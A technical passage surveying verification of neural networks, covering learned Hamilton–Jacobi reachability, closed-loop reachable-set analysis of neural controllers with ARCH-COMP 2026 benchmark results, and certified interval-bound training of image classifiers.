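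Keeping every $y$ with $g_N(x, y) \le \varepsilon$ avoids this. Since $g = 0$ on the graph, we lose no value of $F(x)$. Every pair we keep has $g \le 2\varepsilon$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of the graph. The distance to a graph is always continuous, so the method also works for the sign map and the map on the circle.

Other learned functions have a meaning of their own, and then a small error in the function can be a large error in the set. Let $V$ be any function, and suppose a network $V_N$ is within $\delta$ of it at every point. If $V_N \le -\delta$ then $V \le 0$, and if $V \le 0$ then $V_N \le \delta$. Therefore

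$$\{V_N \le -\delta\} \;\subseteq\; \{V \le 0\} \;\subseteq\; \{V_N \le \delta\}$$

The outer set can be much too large where $V$ is nearly flat. For example, a system that obeys $\dot x = -x$ and fails at $x \le 0$ moves from a positive $x$ towards 0 but never reaches it. If $V$ is the smallest position the system reaches within time $T$, then $V(x) = e^{-T}x$ for positive $x$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a perfect network, the outer set reaches up to $x = 0.03$ for $T = 1$, to 1.5 for $T = 5$ and to 220 for $T = 10$. In general, if $V$ grows by at least $s$ per unit of distance outside the true set, the outer set extends at most $2\delta/s$ beyond it.

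### Learned Hamilton–Jacobi value functions

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses a function of this kind to find the states from which a system cannot be kept safe. Let the state follow $\dot x = f(x, u, d)$, where $u$ is the control and $d$ a disturbance, and let failure mean $g(x) \le 0$. The value $V(\tau, x)$ is the lowest value of $g$ during the remaining time $\tau$, when the control does its best to keep $g$ high and the disturbance does its worst. The set $\{x : V(\tau, x) \le 0\}$, called the backward reachable tube, contains the states from which the disturbance can force a failure in time. The value function satisfies

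$$\max\{\, \partial_\tau V - H,\;\; V - g \,\} = 0, \qquad V(0, x) = g(x), \qquad H = \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d)$$

$V$ cannot exceed $g$, because the minimum is taken over times that include the present. Where $V$ is below $g$, $V$ changes at the rate $H$.

The traditional method solves the equation on a grid. With 81 points per axis, a problem with three state variables needs about 530,000 points, and one with 13 needs more than $10^{24}$. Ordinary grid solvers also ignore the error between grid points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) accounts for this error by computing a sound lower bound on the value in each grid cell, and an upper bound if there are finitely many controls. It splits the cells that remain undecided. Its examples have at most five state variables.

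DeepReach replaces the grid with a network $V_\theta(\tau, x)$. Training reduces the equation's error at randomly sampled times and states, so it needs no known solutions. It starts near $\tau = 0$, where $V = g$, and gradually extends to longer times. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation required depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, not on the number of state variables. But *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics remain difficult. Later versions satisfy the condition at $\tau = 0$ exactly by setting $V_\theta = g + \tau \cdot \mathrm{NN}_\theta$, where $\mathrm{NN}_\theta$ is the raw network output, or add training examples from simulated runs in which a planner chooses the controls.

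### From a small training error to a certified set

Using the nested sets requires a bound on the error of $V_\theta$, but training only measures how far $V_\theta$ is from satisfying the equation at sampled points. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a short argument. The residual is $r = \partial_\tau V_\theta - H$, with $H$ computed from $V_\theta$. The argument applies when $V_\theta$ equals $g$ at $\tau = 0$, never exceeds $g$, and has a residual of at most $\rho$ everywhere.

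1. Let $W = V_\theta - \rho\tau$. Its time derivative is lower by $\rho$ and its gradient in $x$ is the same, so its residual is at most 0.
2. A standard result, the comparison principle, says that such a $W$ is never above the true value function.
3. So $V_\theta \le V + \rho\tau$, and the set $\{V_\theta \le \rho\tau\}$ contains every truly unsafe state.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a two-sided version. If $V_\theta$ has an error below $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time and satisfies the equation with an error below $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere, then it is within $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\tau$ of $V$. They check both conditions over a whole region with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas. If the solver finds a violation, they train further near that point and check again. Once it shows that there are no violations,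 the nested sets are certified.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is bounded and Lipschitz in the state, and that the controls and disturbances come from compact sets. The region checked also has to be large enough, because the value at a state depends on where its trajectories go. If the speed is at most $C$, an extra margin of $C\tau$ around the states of interest is enough. The worked example has only two state variables, position and velocity. No algorithm can decide all nonlinear formulas of this kind.

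Givens and colleagues work with much larger systems, but without a complete proof. Their method, ConDR, is designed to keep $V_\theta$ below $V$, whereas DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally and so can classify unsafe states as safe. ConDR sets $V_\theta = g - \tau\,\mathrm{softplus}(\mathrm{NN}_\theta)$, which can never exceed $g$, and trains the residual to be at most $-\varepsilon$. Since a function that classifies every state as unsafe could also satisfy these two limits, another training term pushes $V_\theta$ up until it meets one of them. The exact solution of this shifted problem lies between $V - \varepsilon\tau$ and $V$. If a trained network's residual were at most $-\varepsilon$ everywhere, its unsafe set would contain every unsafe state even if errors in the system model changed $H$ by up to $\varepsilon$.

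Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on four systems over one unit of time, from a pursuit between two aircraft with three state variables to a quadrotor with 13. ConDR classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and an improved version of it did, and led to fewer collisions when the learned function was used to decide when to override the controller. But the trained network only approximates the exact solution, and its largest residual can only be estimated from finitely many samples. Those samples could miss a narrow region with a larger residual, just as a million random tests missed the small cube.

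## What happens when the network runs in a loop with a physical system?

Hamilton–Jacobi methods work backwards from the failure states, but most verifiers for neural controllers work forwards from the possible initial states, one control step at a time. Unlike a check of a single pass through a network, these verifiers use the bound from one step as the input to the next, so any looseness carries over and can grow.

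### Reachable sets and invariants

Let $x$ be the state of a physical system, such as its position and velocity. A controller network $N$ reads the state and returns a command $N(x)$. Write $P(x, u)$ for the state one control period later if the command is $u$. One step of the whole loop is then

$$F(x) = P(x, N(x))$$

If $X_0$ is the set of possible starting states, the reachable sets are

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{k+1} = F(R_k)$$

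and $R_k$ contains exactly the states the system can be in after $k$ steps.

For unlimited time, we take the union $R$ of all the $R_k$, which is called the collecting semantics of the loop. It is the least set that contains $X_0$ and is closed under $F$, meaning that $F(R) \subseteq R$. It is closed because $F$ sends each $R_k$ to $R_{k+1}$, which is also in the union. It is the least such set because any set with these two properties contains $X_0 = R_0$, therefore $F(R_0) = R_1$, and so on.

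The system is safe if $R$ contains no forbidden state. Programmers check software for the same property, for example when they verify that a concurrent program can never deadlock (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

We do not need to compute $R$ to prove safety. It is enough to find an inductive invariant, a set $I$ such that

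$$X_0 \subseteq I, \qquad F(I) \subseteq I, \qquad I \text{ contains no forbidden state}$$

Since $R$ is the least set with the first two properties, it lies inside $I$, so the system is safe forever. The condition $F(I) \subseteq I$ involves only one step and has the same form as $f(S) \subseteq Y$, so a verifier for single passes can check it if the verifier can also handle $P$.

The set of all permitted states is usually not an invariant. Suppose a cart with position $p$ and speed $v$ follows

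$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = \tfrac12 v$$

where the dash marks the next state, and must never pass $p = 10$. It starts at $p = 0$ with a speed between 0 and 5. The state $p = 10$, $v = 1$ is permitted, but the next position is 11. A suitable invariant is the set where $v \ge 0$ and $p + 2v \le 10$, because

$$p' + 2v' = (p + v) + v = p + 2v$$

This set has a slanted edge, and no bounded box can replace it, because any box that contains the starting states also contains a state with the box's largest position and a speed of 5. From that state, the next position is outside the box.

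Sometimes a verifier finds an invariant while computing reachable sets. If its over-approximation of $R_k$ lies inside one it computed for an earlier step, the union of all the sets so far is closed under $F$, and a proof for $k$ steps becomes a proof for all time. This cannot always happen, since safety over unlimited time is undecidable in general. Benchmarks usually set a time limit instead.

### How errors compound

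Consider the loop

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x, \qquad x_0 \in [-1, 1]$$

The controller always pushes $x$ towards 0, and the exact reachable set halves at each step. Interval analysis computes $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for $u$ and adds this to $[-1, 1]$ to get $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The sum ignores how $u$ depends on $x$, so it includes the case where $x = 1$ and $u = 0.5$, although the controller outputs $u = 0.5$ only at $x = -1$. The same error occurs at every later step.

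| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True radius | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Interval radius | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | 57.7 |

After ten steps, the interval is about 59,000 times too wide. Interval analysis also cannot find an invariant here, because it widens every interval of nonzero width by 50%.

For this controller we could simplify $x - 0.5x$ by hand. A neural network allows no such simplification, but the linear bounds that verifiers use for a single pass do nearly as well. Suppose they show that $N(x)$ is always within 0.01 of $-0.5x$. Substituting this into the loop gives

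$$x' \in 0.5x + [-0.01, 0.01]$$

so a radius of $r$ becomes $0.5r + 0.01$. After ten steps it is 0.021, and it never falls below 0.02. Each step adds a new error, but the loop shrinks the old ones.

A loop that pushes states apart magnifies these errors. If distances grow by 10% per step and the verifier adds an error of only 0.01 at each step, the total error reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps.

### The wrapping effect

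Suppose now that each step rotates the state $(x_1, x_2)$ by 45 degrees around the origin, and that the starting set is the square $[-1, 1]^2$. After one step, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original square. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses it in a new one, which is wider by another factor of $\sqrt2$. Eight steps make a full turn, so the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

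This is called the wrapping effect. It occurs even though the analysis finds the smallest possible box at every step, and taking smaller steps does not help. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ widens the box by a factor of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, and a full turn in steps of one degree widens it about 480 times. Rotations are common in physical systems. For example, a frictionless pendulum with a small swing traces a circle when we plot its position against its velocity in suitable units.

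### Keeping the state and the command related

Both problems disappear if the verifier writes everything in terms of the same unknowns. In the loop above, let $x_0 = e_1$, where $e_1$ lies between −1 and 1. A zonotope represents the command as $-0.5e_1 + 0.01e_2$, and the next two states are

$$x_1 = 0.5e_1 + 0.01e_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.25e_1 + 0.005e_2 + 0.01e_3$$

Rotations cause no loss either, because they are linear and a rotated zonotope is another zonotope.

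Star sets keep the relation in a similar way. Suppose the state is $c + Va$ and the command is $c_u + V_u a$, with the same coefficients $a$ and the same linear inequalities on them. If the physical system is linear, with $x' = Ax + Bu$, the next state is

$$x' = (Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)\,a$$

and the inequalities stay as they are. The network may add coefficients for its unstable ReLUs, but the inequalities still connect them to the starting state.

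Most physical systems are nonlinear, and their reachable sets can bend. For $t$ in $[-1, 1]$, the states $(t, t^2)$ lie on a parabola, and every zonotope or star that contains this curve also contains the area above it. A Taylor model can follow the curve, because it describes the state by a polynomial in the initial unknowns plus an interval for the error. For example, let $x' = x - 0.5\sin x$ with $x = t$. On $[-1, 1]$, $\sin t$ differs from $t - t^3/6$ by at most $1/120$, so

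$$x' \in 0.5t + \tfrac{1}{12}t^3 + [-0.0042, 0.0042]$$

For the next step, the verifier substitutes this expression into the same formula, keeps the terms up to a chosen degree, and moves the rest into the error interval.

A polynomial zonotope uses polynomials too, but stores the accumulated error as an ordinary zonotope:

$$x = c + \sum_i m_i(\alpha)\, g_i + \sum_j \beta_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_l, \beta_j \in [-1, 1]$$

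Each $m_i$ is a product of powers of the shared unknowns, such as $\alpha_1^2\alpha_2$, and $g_i$ and $h_j$ are vectors. The error terms $h_j$ can point in any direction, so rotating them causes no wrapping.

In all of these formats, the description grows as the loop runs, so verifiers merge small terms from time to time. Merging loses some of the relations and brings back some wrapping.

Verifiers also combine formats. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools for neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physical system. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system, while CROWN-Reach inserts the linear bounds from CROWN into Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, builds a larger system whose state consists of the lower and upper bounds on each variable of the original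 system. Simulating this larger system once gives bounds that enclose every run of the original.

### Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor polynomials

A Taylor polynomial matches a function at the centre of an interval and gets worse towards the ends. Raising the degree does not always help. The sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is smooth on the real line, but its denominator is zero at the complex points $x = \pm i\pi$, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for $|x| < \pi$. On $[-4, 4]$, the Taylor polynomial of degree 8 is wrong by up to 2.1, and that of degree 32 by up to about 700, although the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1.

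In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. On $[-4, 4]$, its error is at most 0.0018 for degree 8 and about $6 \times 10^{-11}$ for degree 32. They prove that the Taylor method cannot give tight bounds at any degree on an interval that extends further from its centre than the function's nearest complex singularity. The Chebyshev method can handle any width, but the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width.

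The difference matters most for controllers that switch between modes. A sharp switch such as $\sigma(x/\tau)$ with small $\tau$ has singularities at $\pm i\pi\tau$, so the Taylor limit is narrowest where the controller switches between two actions. For $\tau = 0.1$, the limit there is 0.31.

The rest of the analysis stays the same. At each step, the verifier replaces the loop function $F$ with a polynomial $q_k$ and adds a set $E_k$ that contains every possible error:

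$$\hat R_{k+1} = q_k(\hat R_k) + E_k \;\supseteq\; F(\hat R_k)$$

where adding two sets means adding every member of one to every member of the other. Soundness carries over from step to step, as it does from layer to layer in a network, so every computed set is an over-approximation. Xie and Alanwar report that the change of polynomial turned some specifications of closed loops from unknown to proven.

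The gain depends on the system. If the step function is a polynomial, neither method needs to approximate it, so both give identical results. For sine, cosine and the exponential function, Chebyshev polynomials can handle intervals at most about twice as wide at the same degree and error. The theory applies only to smooth functions, so it does not cover the kink in a ReLU.

### Between control steps

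A digital controller reads the state $x$ at regular intervals and holds its command $u$ until the next reading. Between readings, the physical system keeps moving according to an equation $\dot x = f(x, u)$, so it could pass through a forbidden region even if it is safe at every reading.

A verifier can rule this out by guessing a box $B$ and checking that no run leaves it during the step. An example is $\dot x = -x$, with $x$ starting in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and a step of 0.1 seconds.

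1. Guess $B = [0.7, 1.2]$. As long as $x$ stays in $B$, its velocity is between −1.2 and −0.7.
2. At these velocities, $x$ can fall by at most 0.12 during the step and cannot rise. It therefore stays in $[0.78, 1.1]$.
3. This interval lies strictly inside $B$. A run would have to cross the gap between them before its velocity could leave the assumed range, and it does not have time to do so. Every run therefore stays in $[0.78, 1.1]$ throughout the step.

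If the check fails, the verifier tries a larger box or a shorter step. A Taylor expansion in time then gives a tighter set for the end of the step. Since $\ddot x = x$ for this system,

$$x(0.1) = (1 - 0.1)\,x(0) + \tfrac{0.1^2}{2}\,x(s)$$

for some time $s$ during the step. We already know that $x(s)$ is in $[0.78, 1.1]$, so $x(0.1)$ is in $[0.8139, 0.9955]$. The exact interval is $[0.8144, 0.9953]$.

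Xie and Alanwar prove properties only of the discrete steps that a standard numerical method would compute. To cover the continuous system, they would have to add two more enclosures to each step, one for the numerical method's error and one for the times between steps. They leave both out because these would be the same for Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials.

### Working backwards

Backward reachability asks which states lead to failure. Let $B_0$ be the set of forbidden states, and define

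$$B_{k+1} = B_0 \cup \{x : F(x) \in B_k\}$$

The system can fail within $k$ steps exactly when some starting state is in $B_k$, so computing $B_k$ once is enough to answer the question for every starting set. But networks are hard to run backwards. If a ReLU returns 0, its input could have been any negative number, so a small set of outputs can come from an unbounded set of inputs.

Lin and colleagues avoid inverting the network by using the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They treat the controller $\pi$ as a fixed part of the system, so only the disturbance $d$ and the error $e$ in the estimated state can still vary:

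$$H = \min_{d,\,e}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,\, \pi(x + e),\, d)$$

If the verifier cannot compute this minimum exactly, it minimises over the box of possible commands instead. This can only lower $H$, so the computed set of unsafe states can be too large but never too small, apart from numerical error in solving the equation. When the exact minimum is available, the method also returns the disturbances and errors that cause a failure. Lin and colleagues argue that the method is less conservative than forward propagation because it is designed to compute the optimal set. However, its grid limits it to a few state variables.

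### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verifiers for systems that evolve in continuous time, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. In 2026, this category used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware as in 2025. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of all four tools repeatable.

The table gives times in seconds. A time alone means that the tool proved the property.

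| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Oscillating cart (TORA), ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
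| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Violated (5.6) | Violated (1.2) | Violated (0.4) |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated (6.8) | Violated (6.1) | Violated (1.9) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | Unknown |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
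| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Smaller set only (227) | Unknown | No result |

The "more robust" pendulum controller fails because its specification is stricter than the other controller's. To show a violation, CORA first searches for a failing run by simulation, then encloses that run with reachable sets, because a simulation alone may contain numerical errors.

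The quadrotor example shows how much the choice of method matters. Six of the quadrotor's 12 state variables can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches and holds the right altitude. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking all six ranges by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the starting set's original volume.

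In the pole-on-a-cart problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the bounds too loose for most tools. CORA proved the property for a starting set with 40% of the original width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume.

No tool has solved spacecraft docking. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. The starting set also leaves little margin, since its fastest and closest state has a speed of 0.396 and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

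In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an intruder is about 130 feet below an aircraft that is already descending. Each second, one of nine small networks issues an advisory, and the pilot can usually choose among three accelerations that comply with it. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. At a starting descent of 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft violates this requirement even if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, it meets the requirement with the middle acceleration but violates it if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

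At 19.5 it holds for both strategies, but this does not quite prove the original property. The next advisory depends on where the aircraft is, so the most dangerous choice now may not be the most dangerous over ten steps. A full proof would have to cover every possible sequence of choices, up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ in total.

Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed, and the tools' verdicts have hardly changed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes a fifth tool, NNV, which uses star sets and did not take part in 2026. NNV needed 1,400 parts and 99 seconds for the single pendulum, and could not decide several other benchmarks, including the quadrotor.

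The controllers are all small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters in a single pass.

### Adaptive cruise control, from specification to verdict

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car with a neural controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. The state consists of the position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ of each car, and both cars obey

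$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2c - 0.0001v^2$$

where $c$ is the commanded acceleration. The car in front has $c = -2$ throughout. For the car behind, a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses $c$ every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance between the cars and the difference in speed. For five seconds, the distance must satisfy

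$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$$

A verifier proceeds as follows.

1. The front car starts between 90 and 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the car behind between 10 and 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2. The distance is therefore between 79 and 100 metres, while the required distance is at most 52.28.
2. The verifier passes these ranges through the network, which gives bounds on the first command.
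3. It encloses the motion of both cars for 0.1 seconds with the command held constant, and checks the distance throughout.
4. The set at the end of this step is the starting set for the next one. After 50 steps without an overlap between the actual and required distances, the property is proved.

All four tools proved it in 2026, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

How much does this tell us about the network? We can find out by replacing it with a controller that holds its speed and never brakes. With air drag, the front car slows down by at most about 2.05 metres per second squared, so it travels at least 138.9 metres in five seconds. The car behind travels at most $5 \times 30.2 = 151$ metres. The distance is then still at least

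$$79 + 138.9 - 151 = 66.9$$

metres, well above the required 52.28. A car that never brakes would therefore pass. From the worst starting state, it would break the distance rule before seven seconds are up and hit the car in front after about ten. The proof is valid, but it is weak evidence that the network brakes in time. A longer time limit would test this better, and an inductive invariant would settle it for the whole braking manoeuvre.

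### When the model is wrong

A proof about a loop is a proof about equations, and the real system may not obey them. The single pendulum shows that even a small change in the model can reverse the verdict. Its angle must lie between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and with this change, a simulated run from one corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range after half a second. (For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but call it verified in the text.)

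The usual reply is to include the possible errors in the model. We add a disturbance $d$ that can take any value in a set $D$ at each step, and define

$$F(S) = \{\, P(x, N(x), d) : x \in S,\; d \in D \,\}$$

The reachable sets then cover every combination of disturbances. For the loop $x' = 0.5x + d$, the interval $[-1, 1]$ is still an invariant if $d$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The disturbance can represent wind, friction or anything else the equations leave out, as long as its effect on each step stays in $D$.

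The unicycle benchmark has a small disturbance $d$ in the acceleration. JuliaReach models $d$ as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run.

The analysis must also account for sensors. Lin and colleagues study a taxiing aircraft whose network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Nobody can write down an equation for everything a camera might see, so they assume that the estimate is the true state plus an error within fixed bounds. They note that one can always choose bounds large enough to contain every error in deployment, although this makes the analysis more conservative. However, it is hard to know how large the bounds need to be.

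Conformance checking uses recordings of the real system to answer this. For each recorded step, we compare the measured next state with the prediction:

$$d_k = x_{k+1} - P(x_k, u_k)$$

If the model predicts 0.50 and we measure 0.58, the difference is 0.08. The set $D$ must contain every such difference, with some allowance for measurement error. If it does, the model can reproduce every recorded run, and any recorded run that begins in $X_0$ stays inside the reachable sets.

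But we can only record finitely many runs, so this part of the argument is again a test, not a proof. The recordings also give little evidence about conditions they don't include, such as icy roads.

Still, the combination is stronger than testing the controller directly. The proof covers every starting state and every sequence of disturbances in $D$, so the tests only have to establish that $D$ is large enough. A monitor can keep checking this in use by computing $d_k$ after every step and switching to a simpler fallback controller as soon as $d_k$ leaves $D$. The state is inside the computed sets until that step, and the fallback controller has to handle whatever state that step produces.

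## Can training find networks that set-based analysis can verify?

Developers usually train a network first and verify it afterwards, but they can also use the bounds during training to make the network easier to verify. In the ARCH-COMP navigation benchmark, for example, training on sets cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Researchers have studied this idea most for image classifiers, where they call it certified training. On CIFAR-10, the best networks are now provably robust on about 65% of test images at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, but only on about 40% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. These networks also misclassify many more unaltered images than ordinary networks do.

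### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If class $i$ has score $s_i$ and the true class is $y$, the loss on one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,s_i - s_y}\Big)$$

The loss is close to 0 when the true class scores much higher than every other class, and it grows when another class's score exceeds the true class's. Interval training computes the same loss from bounds on the scores.

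1. Put a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training image, and store its centre $c$ and its radius $r$ in each coordinate.
2. In each affine layer, replace $c$ by $Wc + b$ and $r$ by $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At each ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the interval.
3. At the output, take the lower bound $l_y$ for the true class and the upper bounds $u_i$ for all the others. This is the worst combination of scores that the intervals allow.
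4. Compute the loss from these scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,u_i - l_y}\Big)$$

5. Adjust the weights to reduce it. Each step is a simple formula in the weights, so the computer can differentiate the loss as usual.

Suppose the true class scores between 1 and 3 and the only other class scores between 0 and 2. At the midpoints the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$, while the interval loss is $\log(1 + e^{1}) \approx 1.31$. Since the intervals are sound, the interval loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ is at least as large as the ordinary loss at every point of the box. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the upper bound $u_i$ of every other class is below the true class's lower bound $l_y$, and the network is provably robust on that box.

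Starting with the full $\varepsilon$ does not work well, because the intervals of an untrained network are extremely wide. A neuron that adds 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1 multiplies their radius by 10, and this can happen again in every layer. Training therefore begins with $\varepsilon = 0$ and raises it gradually, over hundreds of passes through the data in the original method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the loss changes at the same time. It is the mixture

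$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L} + (1 - \kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

and $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 as $\varepsilon$ rises. Later versions choose starting weights that limit the growth of the intervals, which shortens the schedule.

### Why interval training costs accuracy

Training can reduce the interval loss by making the network more robust, but also by making the intervals less loose. The second effect restricts the network more than robustness requires. Consider two hidden neurons without ReLUs,

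$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and the output $h_1 - h_2 = 2x_2$. On a box of radius $\varepsilon$, the output varies by $2\varepsilon$ in each direction. Interval analysis gives each hidden neuron a radius of $2\varepsilon$ and the output a radius of $4\varepsilon$, because it misses the cancellation of $x_1$. Interval training therefore pushes the weights towards networks in which little cancels, and makes many accurate networks unattractive even if they are robust.

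Adversarial training has the opposite weakness. It computes the loss at an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ inside the box, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the box, whereas the interval loss gives an upper bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} \mathcal{L}(x') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

Networks trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ are more accurate and resist attacks well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a complete verifier on 500 images for each of several such networks. The verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and for none at $8/255$.

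The best recent methods aim between the two bounds.

- SABR propagates a smaller box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$, placed around an attacked image but still inside the original box. With $\lambda = 1$ it is interval training, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is adversarial training.
- TAPS splits the network in two. Intervals through the first part give a box of hidden values, and an attack then searches this box for the values that most increase the loss. The attack's underestimate partly offsets the intervals' overestimate.
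- MTL-IBP computes both losses and minimises $(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$.

These losses are no longer upper bounds, so a low value does not prove anything. This is acceptable because a complete verifier, usually α,β-CROWN, checks the network after training, often with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) changes the adversarial part of the mixture. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A second network, the "student", then learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, while the interval loss keeps the student verifiable. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap between the student's class scores. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and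 10%, the best gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas the usual adversarial loss keeps falling as the gap grows. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, but its student matches the values in the teacher's last hidden layer.

Experiments with the mixing weight support the claim that pure interval training restricts networks too much. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$, the weight on the bounds, from 0.05 to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once $\alpha$ was too small.

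### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. All networks except SortNet have the same basic seven-layer ReLU design. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who retuned older methods with an automatic search. Each of these rows shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy of those they list. The other rows come from Melis and colleagues.

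| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 55.99 (69.18) | 35.35 (50.98) | 21.60 (32.12) |
| CROWN-IBP | 60.94 (76.33) | 34.41 (52.47) | 22.20 (30.82) |
| SABR | 64.44 (80.15) | 34.96 (54.93) | 28.86 (40.61) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.54 (79.87) | 35.27 (54.18) | 30.67 (39.75) |
| TAPS or a variant | 64.21 (77.05) | 35.25 (49.96) | 22.31 (30.63) |
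| CC-Dist | 64.60 (81.55) | 35.52 (55.13) | 27.88 (43.78) |
| AD-CERT | 65.08 (79.21) | 35.84 (53.69) | 28.19 (40.06) |
| SortNet | 56.94 (67.72) | 40.39 (54.84) | 18.18 (25.69) |

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 14.12% certified accuracy and 28.62% ordinary accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, which is one brightness level.

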